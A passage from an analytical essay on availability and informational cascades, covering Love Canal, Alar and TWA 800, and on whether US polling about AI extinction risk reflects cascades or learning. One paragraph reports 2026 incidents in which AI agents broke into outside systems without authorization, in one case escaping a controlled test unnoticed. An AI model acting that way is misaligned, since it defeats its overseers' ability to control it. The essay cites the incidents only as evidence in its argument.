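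### A crowd of careful reasoners

An informational cascade can lead sensible, honest people to agree on something false. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model in 1992, and a simple version of it shows how this happens.

Suppose a waste dump is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each resident has a private piece of evidence, or signal, which is correct 60 per cent of the time. The residents give their opinions one after another, and each hears the earlier residents' opinions but not their signals. Everyone wants to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a coin.

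The first resident simply reports her signal. If the second resident's signal agrees with her opinion, he repeats it. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin. When the dump is in fact safe, their opinions come out as follows:

| First two opinions | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both "safe" | 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) | 0.48 |
| Both "dangerous" | 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) | 0.28 |
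| One of each | 1 − 0.48 − 0.28 | 0.24 |

Suppose the first two residents have said "dangerous" but the third resident's own signal says "safe". Two such opinions have a probability of 0.48 if the dump is dangerous and 0.28 if it is safe, so they favour danger by about 1.71 to 1. Her own signal favours safety by only 1.5 to 1 (0.6 divided by 0.4). Taken together, the evidence puts the probability of danger at about 53 per cent, so she says "dangerous" too. She would have said the same whatever her signal was, so the fourth resident learns nothing from her opinion. He and everyone after him therefore face the same choice she did, and they also say "dangerous".

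If the first two residents disagree, their opinions cancel out and the third starts afresh, as if she were the first. The process repeats with each new pair until two people agree. The probability that the town settles on the wrong answer is therefore

0.28 + (0.24 × 0.28) + (0.24² × 0.28) + … = 0.28 / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.368

or about 37 per cent. Agreement comes quickly. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people have spoken is 0.24⁵, which is less than 1 in 1,000.

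A resident who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40 per cent of the time, so listening to the others hardly helps. If 101 residents wrote down their signals in secret and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. The town has plenty of evidence, but most of it never becomes public. Better signals help, but even if each is right 80 per cent of the time, the town still goes wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

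In this model, additional believers provide no new evidence once a cascade has begun. The shared belief has a 63 per cent chance of being true whether ten people or ten million hold it, and anyone who understood the process would be no more confident than that. Kuran and Sunstein go further than the model when they say that a claim seems increasingly valid as more people believe it. This requires people to treat copied opinions as new evidence. The availability heuristic could lead them to do so, because they hear the claim more often without asking where each speaker got it.

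Cascades are also fragile in the model. If someone published a single test result that contradicted the crowd and was no more reliable than one resident's signal, people would go back to using their own evidence. Real scares can be much harder to stop. Kuran and Sunstein attribute this partly to reputation, since people who privately change their minds may keep quiet. Distrust may also contribute, because a reassuring report does little to calm people who think its source is hiding something.

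### Love Canal

Love Canal, Kuran and Sunstein's main example, was an abandoned waterway in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company filled it with more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. It then covered the waste with earth and sold the site to the local school board for $1. A neighbourhood of more than 200 houses grew up around the site, with a school and playground on the site itself.

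In 1976, after several years of unusually heavy rain, Love Canal overflowed. Local papers reported burnt children, sickening smells and black sludge. Tests found carcinogens in basements near the dump, but at low levels that the EPA did not consider threatening. In June 1978, Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, noticed the stories. She took a petition door to door, became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to tell their doctors everything, even if they had five pimples this month instead of three. Kuran and Sunstein regard her as the leading availability entrepreneur in the case.

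That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two out of the area. Other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. Governor Hugh Carey, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to relocate 239 families, and President Carter declared a federal emergency. In 1980 a study for the Justice Department reported abnormal chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked it before the EPA's reviewers had examined it, and the *New York Times* put it on the front page. An expert panel that Carey had appointed endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but the panel had little influence. In May residents held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

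Congress passed the Superfund law later that year, with $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein argued that nobody had proved that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone, and that the money could have saved many more lives if the government had spent it on other dangers, such as poor diet.

They did not claim that the scare alone produced the law, since the EPA had been drafting one before the publicity began. Richard Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, traces the congressional hearings to both the Love Canal evacuation and similar cases in other contaminated communities.

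Kuran and Sunstein's doubt about whether Love Canal was contaminated ("assuming it occurred") now looks misplaced. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea et al., 2008) describes the landfill as one of the most seriously contaminated hazardous waste sites in the country, with at least 200 chemicals in it. In more than 800 air samples from 400 houses, the levels of two industrial chemicals were highest in the homes nearest the landfill. People had complained to local officials about the smell since the late 1950s. Some residents therefore had their own evidence and were not simply repeating their neighbours' claims.

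Later research on the residents' health gives Kuran and Sunstein more support. Gensburg and colleagues followed 6,181 former residents until 1996. The death rate was 4 per cent higher than in New York State outside New York City, with a margin of error from 4 per cent lower to 12 per cent higher. Deaths from heart attacks were 39 per cent above the state rate but no higher than in the surrounding county, so the cause may have been regional. Deaths from accidents, suicide and other injuries were 41 per cent above the state rate. The team could not say whether the landfill had contributed to these injury deaths, and did not rule out psychological stress or chemical damage to the nervous system.

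The results for cancer were similar. Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues (2009), in *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents*, found 5 per cent fewer cancers than the state rate predicted, a difference that could easily be chance. Bladder and kidney cancers were 44 and 48 per cent more common than expected, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance. The team also explained that the alarming chromosome study had tested a small group of volunteers, had no comparison group, and had not blinded the laboratory to whose samples it was examining. A better-designed study found no excess of chromosome abnormalities.

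These findings make a large rise in deaths or cancers unlikely, but they cannot exclude a smaller one. The residents in the cancer study had a median age of only 30 when it began, and the team recommended following them for longer. Gensburg and colleagues call the early health studies "largely equivocal or contradictory". Yet *The NIEHS Superfund Research Program*, a review of the research programme that grew out of the Superfund law, still describes Love Canal as linked to a high rate of miscarriages and birth defects. Kuran and Sunstein could cite this as an example of a belief that persisted after the evidence no longer supported it.

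Studies of deaths and cancers among residents would also miss harm to newborns, and later evidence on such harm from other waste sites is less favourable to their argument. Currie, Greenstone and Moretti (2011), in *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health*, studied births between 1989 and 2003 in five large states. They compared mothers living within 2,000 metres of a Superfund site with mothers living 2,000 to 5,000 metres away, before and after the clean-up. The more distant group allowed them to account for changes that would have happened anyway, such as improvements in medical care. Before a clean-up, living close to a site was associated with a 20 to 25 per cent higher risk of congenital anomalies (abnormalities present at birth).

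An Italian study, *Congenital Anomalies in Contaminated Sites*, found smaller excesses of 7 per cent in areas with landfills and 10 per cent in areas with petrochemical plants. It compared whole areas with their regions, so other differences between the populations may explain some of the excess. About 2.5 per cent of births in the study involved an anomaly. If the American rate were the same, a rise of 20 to 25 per cent would mean five or six more affected babies in every 1,000.

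Currie and colleagues' result counts against the sweeping view, which Kuran and Sunstein quoted, that hazardous waste sites pose an "almost negligible" risk compared with more basic dangers. It does not show that the people of Love Canal were right about their own illnesses, because waste sites differ in what they contain and how it escapes. A clean-up may also attract healthier or wealthier families to a neighbourhood, which could account for some of the improvement. If the association is causal, a law that Congress passed in the middle of a scare prevented some harm. The law may still have been poor value, since the same money might have prevented more harm elsewhere.

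### Alar and TWA Flight 800

In the Alar case, campaigners planned the publicity in advance. Growers sprayed Alar on apples to keep them on the tree longer. About one per cent of it was UDMH, a substance that caused tumours in rodents at high doses. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, used preliminary results to estimate that 4,700 to 6,200 preschool children would develop cancer, or about one in 4,200 of those exposed. The NRDC planned for the story "to achieve a life of its own", as Kuran and Sunstein quote it. The television programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep founded a campaign group.

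Schools stopped serving apples, and one caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The EPA put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had collapsed. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market before the end of the year. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. A United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

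Kuran and Sunstein mention in a footnote that David Rall and Philip Landrigan disagreed, defending the science behind the campaign in the *Washington Post* in 1998. The growers sued the broadcaster and lost because the court held that they could not prove the programme's statements false, but the ruling did not establish that the statements were true.

The EPA's final estimate is also less reassuring than it looks. The NRDC's figures imply that some 20 to 26 million children were exposed. At a risk of one in 250,000, about 80 to 100 of them would develop cancer. Washington growers' losses were between $1.2 million and $1.6 million for each of those cancers, less than the $3 million to $7 million that Heinzerling cited as the usual value of a statistical life. This comparison is rough, because it leaves out growers in other states, not every cancer is fatal, and withdrawing the chemical had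 no benefit if the United Nations panel was right. Still, the withdrawal was not necessarily a mistake, even if the risk was exaggerated sixtyfold. Kuran and Sunstein have a better case against the panic itself, since without it growers could have switched to a substitute at much lower cost.

TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing all 230 people on board, and rumours of a bomb or missile spread at once. Kuran and Sunstein report indications that officials did not believe the rumours but took them seriously in public, because a denial would have seemed callous. A White House commission recommended new security measures within 45 days, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law. The measures cost taxpayers an estimated $400 million a year, and the total, including costs to airlines and passengers, apparently exceeded $6 billion. By making flying more expensive and less convenient,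 the measures may also have led some people to drive instead, which is more dangerous.

Investigators later blamed an explosion in a fuel tank, and none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or missile. The rumours about the crash were wrong, but the case for airport security never depended on that crash alone. The attacks of 11 September 2001 showed that terrorism against airliners was a serious danger. The 1996 measures did not prevent those attacks, and the attacks do not show that the measures were worth their cost.

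It is also unclear how much a cascade contributed. Kuran and Sunstein say that there is no cascade when millions of people see the same disaster and each becomes frightened independently. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether people's fear rose as they heard others express it. Identifying a reputational cascade would require comparing what people said in public with what they said anonymously. The account of Flight 800 contains neither kind of evidence. The evidence from Love Canal is better, because Gibbs described in a memoir how worry spread through meetings and conversations between neighbours.

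### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Kuran and Sunstein chose these cases because they thought each had led to unjustified regulation. In a footnote they say their argument doesn't depend on the particular examples, since readers who reject one can supply another. That is a fair defence of the mechanism, which could exist even if all three fears were justified. But they also call cascades a major, perhaps the leading, source of the scares that distort federal regulation, and a few cases chosen as illustrations can't show how often cascades go wrong. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) still discussed Love Canal and Alar twelve years later.

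The article's longer list of cascades includes McCarthyism as well as the struggle for black civil rights, the fall of communism and the campaign against smoking. Kuran and Sunstein say that cascades often do good by overcoming "public torpor". For example, when people who complain about second-hand smoke look petty, nobody wants to be the first to object, even if many would like a change, and a campaign can make it acceptable to speak. In such cases the entrepreneur uses the same methods as in a false scare but draws attention to a real problem.

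Kuran and Sunstein observe that public concern about the ozone layer rose within a few years, much faster than the scientific evidence had built up. They also cite work by James Hammitt which holds that cost-benefit analysis helped bring about regulation of chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that damage the layer. In this case, public fear and cost-benefit analysis, the method technocrats prefer, supported the same policy.

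In the sequential model, someone who learned only that a belief had spread through a cascade, and concluded that it was false, would be wrong 63 per cent of the time. Learning that a belief spread this way is therefore a reason to stop treating the number of believers as evidence, but it does not justify adopting the opposite view. Andreessen also accepts this limit.

Showing that a cascade has produced an error requires comparing the belief with evidence that the cascade could not have shaped. Death records from Love Canal largely meet this standard, because fear in a neighbourhood cannot easily change how many residents die. The chromosome study does not, because it relied on volunteers from a community that already feared serious harm.

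The comparison also requires a specific belief. The evidence counts against the idea that Love Canal greatly shortened residents' lives, but not against the idea that living near chemical waste can harm newborns. The evidence on Alar counts against a risk of one in 4,200, but doesn't settle whether the risk was one in 250,000 or zero.

A belief proven wrong may still have been reasonable. In the model, the town is wrong 37 per cent of the time even though everyone reasons well.

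The model also works in the other direction. If the dump is dangerous, the town has the same 37 per cent chance of agreeing that it is safe. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge that whole nations may come to think their environment clean merely because everyone else seems to think so, and that such errors can cost many lives. They give the example of rape on a university campus. If people show contempt for women who report it, fewer women report it, the danger seems smaller, and the next victim finds it harder to come forward.

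Even at Love Canal, people may at first have worried too little. *Toxic Tales*, a review of histories of pollution, notes that the city acquired the site in 1953 despite warnings about the waste. Richard Newman, a historian whose book it discusses, sees the lack of concern as typical of a period that trusted in a clean "synthetic future". People may have trusted the chemical industry for reasons of their own, so this does not prove there was a cascade. But families moved in beside 21,000 tons of chemical waste, and about twenty years passed before their fears became national news.

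## Whether public concern about AI extinction fits the two mechanisms

Most Americans now tell pollsters that there is at least some risk of AI destroying humanity. Under P1, such concern comes from vivid scenarios that make people ignore the odds, and under P2, it comes from people copying one another. Pollsters seldom ask what would change a person's mind, so their results cannot settle either claim. The results do show how common the fear is, how it ranks among other fears, and when it rose or fell, and both mechanisms have implications for all three.

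### What people tell pollsters

The pollster YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In April 2023, 19 per cent of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 per cent. The total was 43 per cent that November, assuming the usual order of answers (YouGov 2023), and 36 per cent by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs, a marketing website. YouGov (2025) found 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June.

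Three polls from 2026 used other questions. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters by *The Argument*, an online magazine. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for *Politico* in mid-September, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives detailed results. Quinnipiac University Poll published the third, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on 30 September.

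| Poll | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% concerned, including 16% very concerned |
| *The Argument*, May–June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% say it is likely |
| *Politico*, September 2026 | How great the risk is that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
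| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned, including 38% very concerned |

Much of the spread comes from the wording. Someone can be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", as Quinnipiac put it, while thinking the chance is one in a hundred. Similarly, someone who thinks extinction unlikely but terrible may give the same answer to YouGov's question as someone who thinks it likely. The 27 per cent in *The Argument*'s poll come closest to saying that they expect extinction, but "likely" may mean 30 per cent to one voter and 80 per cent to another. None of these results includes a numerical probability.

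In 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether AI was just the latest in a long line of useful technologies or was very different and "threatens to harm humans and society". The question did not mention extinction, and each answer drew 49 per cent (BetaNews, *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't*, 2025). A politician could find a respectable poll to show either that the public was terrified or that it was calm.

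### How extinction ranks among other worries

Americans are less worried about AI causing extinction than about more ordinary harms. In June 2025, YouGov found that 16 per cent were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63 per cent were very concerned about misleading video and audio, half about growing dependence on technology, and 46 per cent about people spending less time together face to face. If vividness determined what people fear about AI, extinction should rank near the top, since no other harm is as dramatic.

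Later polls show a similar order of worries. When YouGov asked about technology in general in 2026, 41 per cent worried that some technology would end the human race, while 84 per cent worried about misinformation and 83 per cent about privacy. TechRadar, reporting on a Pew Research Center poll, called job loss most people's biggest fear about AI. Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52 per cent chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found more worry about misuse than about AI acting by itself, though most people worried about both.

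AI does not rank especially high among possible causes of extinction either. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 1,128 citizens, people chose up to three causes that they thought most likely to wipe out humanity. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change with 34, a pandemic with 26 and an asteroid with 22. AI got 16 per cent, about the same as a volcano or tsunami. A zombie apocalypse got 3 per cent and an alien invasion 2. Films have shown both in as much detail as killer machines, so vivid fiction alone does not make people name something as a likely cause of extinction. People probably chose AI more often than zombies because AI exists.

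These rankings count against P1 as critics usually put it, that fear of extinction drives the demand for AI laws. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 per cent of respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 25 per cent were not concerned about human survival. Because these figures add up to 111 per cent, at least 11 per cent of respondents must be in both groups. That means at least 44 per cent of those unconcerned about human survival still want the standards. Most of the other supporters may also have reasons besides extinction, such as fraud or jobs.

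Unlike most questions about regulation, this one also mentioned a drawback, slower development. Sunstein thought people took more account of probability when they could see what they would give up. Respondents could weigh this loss, but it was vague, because nobody told them how much slower development would be or what they would miss.

*The Argument*'s poll is harder still to reconcile with P1. Only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, or a quarter of all voters, left it out of their top two. Jain argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Some who think extinction likely may expect it only in the distant future, or believe no government can prevent it. But people too afraid to consider the odds at all would be unlikely to rank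 AI below grocery prices.

One could call this indifference probability neglect too, since the voters' own high estimate of the chance seems to make little difference to what they want. This neglect would make them too calm rather than too fearful, and would lead to too little regulation.

None of these polls tests P1 directly, because the pollsters didn't give different groups different probabilities of extinction. Probability neglect therefore remains untested as an explanation of public support for AI laws, and the critics who rely on it are extrapolating from experiments on electric shocks, arsenic and the side effects of medicines.

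### An evening at Harvard

One study did ask people for probabilities. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a public talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

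Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the audience's anonymous answers from before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI would be to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" if companies went on developing it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges. Among the 89 who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range. The paper uses the midpoints of these ranges and reports a rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

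The change in the median overstates the shift, because the ranges are 20 points wide. The mean rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience did not change their answer. The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject were the most likely to change theirs. Nine of them chose a higher range and none a lower one, and their average rose by 12 points. The average rose by only three points among those who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two chose a lower range and none a higher one.

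People who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical of the public. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they found the talk unconvincing. Those who stayed had just spent an hour listening to Soares, who wanted them to worry and was also a co-author of the study. Some may have felt they ought to give the answers he wanted, although nobody could see their responses. The study also had no second audience that heard a sceptic instead, and a sceptic might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

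Even if one accepts the figures, they are not evidence of probability neglect. A person who puts the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50 per cent would be foolish not to want strong precautions. If there is an error, it is in the 50 per cent estimate. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5 per cent, though they were not told to assume that companies would go unimpeded. If the researchers were right, the Harvard audience was overestimating the risk about tenfold before Soares spoke, which is the kind of mistake the availability heuristic can produce. But the researchers may have been wrong, or three years of progress may have changed the answer.

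Before the talk, 93 per cent of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, although 43 per cent of the 89 participants put the risk below 40 per cent. A sensible person might prioritise reducing even a 1 per cent risk, so broad agreement among people with different estimates is no sign of faulty reasoning, even if it looks insensitive to the odds at first.

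The newcomers' large shift has more than one possible explanation. People who know little about a subject should learn more from an hour's argument than people who have heard it before, but they are also the most likely to defer to a confident speaker. The newcomers' confidence in their own estimates rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares treat this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs, though a good speaker with a bad argument might have the same effect.

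Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested such messages on a much larger and less select group in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, as a source of harm in the present, or as beneficial. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, so a few lines of text with little evidence in them can change what people say about the danger. This gives some support to P2, which requires beliefs to spread through repetition.

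However, the headlines did not make people less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and those harms worried participants more throughout. Breyer complained that publicity over a small risk diverts attention from a larger one. Hoes and Gilardi found no sign of this among individuals. It could still happen in a legislature, which has time for only a few bills, or in an agency with a fixed budget.

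### Contagion or learning

People who argue that there has been a cascade usually start with two public statements from 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Kestin and Soares cite a poll in which 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the statement by July.

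Most voters cannot judge the technical arguments, so a list of eminent names is about the best evidence they have. They then hear the warning again from newspapers and from one another. Kuran and Sunstein described campaigners who feed this process on purpose, and some groups in the AI debate spend money to do so. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published its own survey, in which nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. The survey may be accurate, but publishing it also signals to readers and legislators that most people already agree with the group that paid for it.

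News reports of polls can do the same without anyone planning it. *Politico*'s September poll was covered by the conservative *Blaze* and the progressive *Common Dreams*. The figure in the *Common Dreams* headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, is the sum of the three highest answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported the result to readers in Pakistan. These headlines may have made the danger seem more real to readers, even though the poll is evidence only of what Americans believe.

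In *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) warn that frequent headlines about existential risk could persuade people regardless of the evidence. They add that companies could similarly create a false sense of safety by repeating that their products are robustly tested. They use "availability cascade" as another name for the tendency to believe repeated statements, but the two are worth distinguishing. One advertiser can repeat a slogan until people believe it, whereas in Kuran and Sunstein's theory the belief must also spread because people observe what others think or fear what others will say.

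In the YouGov results, concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, which does not fit a cascade that began in 2023. If the letters had started a process in which each person persuaded helped to persuade others, concern should have grown for some time and then stayed high, because people who had joined in would find it awkward to back out. The March letter was already public in April 2023, so some of the early concern may have been a reaction to it, but if so the reaction faded. General attitudes followed a similar course. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans had become more favourable to AI for two years before becoming less favourable in 2026. Semafor reports that the share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent to nearly 40 per cent in a year.

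An informational cascade can collapse when people get evidence of their own, and by the end of 2024 many people had used a chatbot without being harmed. But the fall in concern is also hard to explain if people were simply learning about AI. The systems became far more capable during those months, so a public that followed their progress closely should have become more worried, or at least no less. Perhaps most people judge AI by the products they use, and they got used to those products faster than the products became frightening.

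The learning account does better in 2026, when there was something specific to learn. AI agents entered outside computer systems without authorization. In one case they had escaped a controlled test at OpenAI, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* notes that neither OpenAI nor the company they broke into knew at first. These incidents were far less serious than extinction and don't prove that AI will cause it, but they do bear on whether companies control what they have built. Andreessen assumed that companies have this control when he dismissed the danger. A person who became more worried after hearing about the incidents was responding to evidence.

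In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over the possibility that AI would wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked there, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Several heads of AI companies called for slower development. These warnings are testimony, not events, but they come from people who can see things that outsiders cannot, and who in some cases stand to lose money by speaking. The public should give such testimony some weight, but less to ten warnings from colleagues who talk every day than to ten from people who reached the same view separately. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind they are hearing.

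Kuran and Sunstein thought that most cascades begin with a striking event, so the incidents could have been both good evidence and the start of a cascade. A survey taken during the news coverage cannot distinguish concern based on the evidence from concern spread by a cascade. *Politico*'s poll ran from 13 to 15 September, just after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September found that 69 per cent of Americans had followed the story.

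Polls that span the summer show less change than one might expect. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. The September figure alone, based on 1,277 respondents, has a margin of error of nearly three points, so the rise could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Both questions were about AI in general, and views on extinction may have changed more.

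Concern about AI causing human extinction has risen mainly among liberals. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61 per cent for liberals and 44 per cent for conservatives. Both groups could read the same reports of the same incidents, so it is hard to see why only one responded if evidence alone drove the change.

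This partisan gap is the best support for P2 in the American data. It suggests that people take their view of the danger partly from their own political side, since President Trump, whom most conservatives support, favours developing AI fast. But the gap may also reflect trust in government. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found that the parties differ widely in how much they trust the United States to regulate AI, and someone who trusts the government to handle a problem can reasonably worry less about it. The size of the gap also depends on the question. In *Politico*'s poll, 72 per cent of voters on the left and 61 per cent on the right saw at least a moderate risk, but 17 per cent of each said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. A study by Clearer Thinking, using data from October 2025, found no significant effect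 of political alignment on overall concern about AI.

Survey data on people's knowledge of AI are weak evidence against an informational cascade. In such a cascade, the people with the least evidence of their own should be the most ready to follow others. Yet at the end of 2024, 36 per cent of all Americans were concerned about extinction, compared with 49 per cent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. The evidence is weak because respondents rated their own knowledge, and someone who has listened to many podcasts about AI catastrophe may well claim to know a great deal.

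### Data that would separate the two readings

Frequent surveys with identical questions would help show whether people are learning from incidents or caught in a cascade. If people are learning, concern should jump when they hear of an incident, stay roughly level until the next one, and fall when the news is reassuring. In a cascade, concern should keep rising between incidents as worried people persuade others, and reassuring news should make little difference. Our World in Data points out that most surveys of AI opinion are run only once. However, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked its main questions in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. Most of the second round preceded the publicity over the incidents, so another round with the same wording would allow a before-and-after comparison.

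An experiment could isolate the influence of other people's opinions. Researchers might tell one group that 27 per cent of voters think extinction likely, and another that 63 per cent of Americans see at least a moderate risk. Both statements are true, but neither contains any information about AI itself, so if the second group gave a higher probability of extinction, its members would be copying what they were told others believe. A third group would read a plain account of the incidents without anyone's opinions, and any change in its answers would be a response to the evidence, or at least to the story.

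To find out whether people say they are afraid to please others, researchers could use a list experiment. Half the participants see four unrelated statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four and a fifth, that AI will probably end humanity. If the second group's average is 0.25 higher, about 25 per cent of people privately agree with the fifth statement, though none of them has had to say so. If 40 per cent agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 15 per cent would be voicing a fear they do not hold, as happens in a reputational cascade. If private agreement were higher than public agreement, it would mean that people were hiding their fear to avoid looking foolish.

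### Why there may be too little fear

Availability can also work against concern about extinction, because nobody can recall an example of it. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Yudkowsky concluded that people may underestimate such risks for this reason. The nearest case he mentions is the eruption of the Toba volcano about 75,000 years ago, long before writing existed, which may have left only a few thousand people alive. Yudkowsky, who is Soares's co-author, campaigns on the subject, but his argument rests on the same psychology as the critics'.

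His main evidence comes from floods. People refuse flood insurance even when heavy government subsidies make it cost far less than the expected loss, and those who buy it often let it lapse after a few dry years, as people do with earthquake cover. A 1962 study he quotes found that residents of flood plains treated the worst flood they had recently lived through as the worst they needed to plan for. Dams and levees stopped the small floods, so people felt safe and took fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then did so much damage that the average yearly loss went up.

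The incidents of 2026 could affect the public in the same way. On Yudkowsky's account, people may take a break-in at a technology company as a measure of how bad AI can get, and demand better computer security while ignoring larger dangers. If he is right, concern about hacking should rise after each incident and concern about extinction should hardly move. Critics of AI regulation, by contrast, expect each incident to feed an exaggerated fear of extinction. The surveys described above do not track both concerns through the summer.

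Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, argued more broadly in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016) that governments may overreact to familiar crises but tend to neglect the rarest and worst catastrophes. He reasoned that people have no memory of such events, and that they grow numb as the number of victims rises, so that a billion deaths does not feel a thousand times worse than a million. He also thought that the law deters these disasters poorly, since the damage would exceed anything a culprit could pay, and in the worst case no court would be left to hear the claim. The first two reasons involve the same faults of judgement that Sunstein blamed for excessive regulation, but here they lead to too little regulation.

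People's habit of treating small risks as zero has the same effect. In Quinnipiac's poll, 11 per cent of respondents are not concerned about human survival at all. Some of them may think the danger is impossible, while others may put it at one in a thousand and treat that as zero.

AI extinction has no historical precedent, but films have given people images of it, which complicates the argument that it is hard to imagine. Yudkowsky's chapter suggests that a vivid story can lead people to overestimate one version of a danger while underestimating the danger as a whole. In an experiment he describes, students due to travel to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, but only $7.44 for terrorism insurance on the entire trip, including that flight. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will go wrong. If seven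 independent events each have a 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. A public that thinks of AI risk as a robot uprising may therefore overestimate the chance of an uprising and overlook other routes to extinction, such as the slow erosion of institutions.

A promised benefit can also make people neglect probability, as a sea view or a free massage did for some of the students Pachur and colleagues studied. Supporters of AI promise very attractive benefits, including cures for diseases. CBS News found that most Americans expect AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 35.6 per cent agreed that the potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create AI. The question left out how likely the benefits were, how much sooner they would arrive without regulation,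 and what risk people would have to accept. Someone who opposes an AI law because it might delay a cure for cancer should be able to say how probable the cure is, how long the delay would last, and at what probability of extinction they would accept the delay.

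## Whether experts can supply a reliable probability of AI extinction

Critics can call the public too frightened of AI only if they know roughly how frightened it ought to be. When Kuran and Sunstein criticized the panic over Alar, they could cite the EPA's final estimate of the danger, which was about a sixtieth of the campaigners' figure. P3 has to provide a comparable figure for AI. Under P3, expert estimates of extinction-level harm are both reliable and low, and the critique depends on both. If reliable estimates were high, the public would be right to worry, or might not be worrying enough. If the estimates were low but experts had no way of knowing the probability, they would not show that the public is too frightened.

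For a technocrat, a "low" probability must mean one below the break-even probability of the law in question, which was 1 in 100,000 for the imaginary law that cost the equivalent of 80,000 lives.

### Surveys of AI researchers

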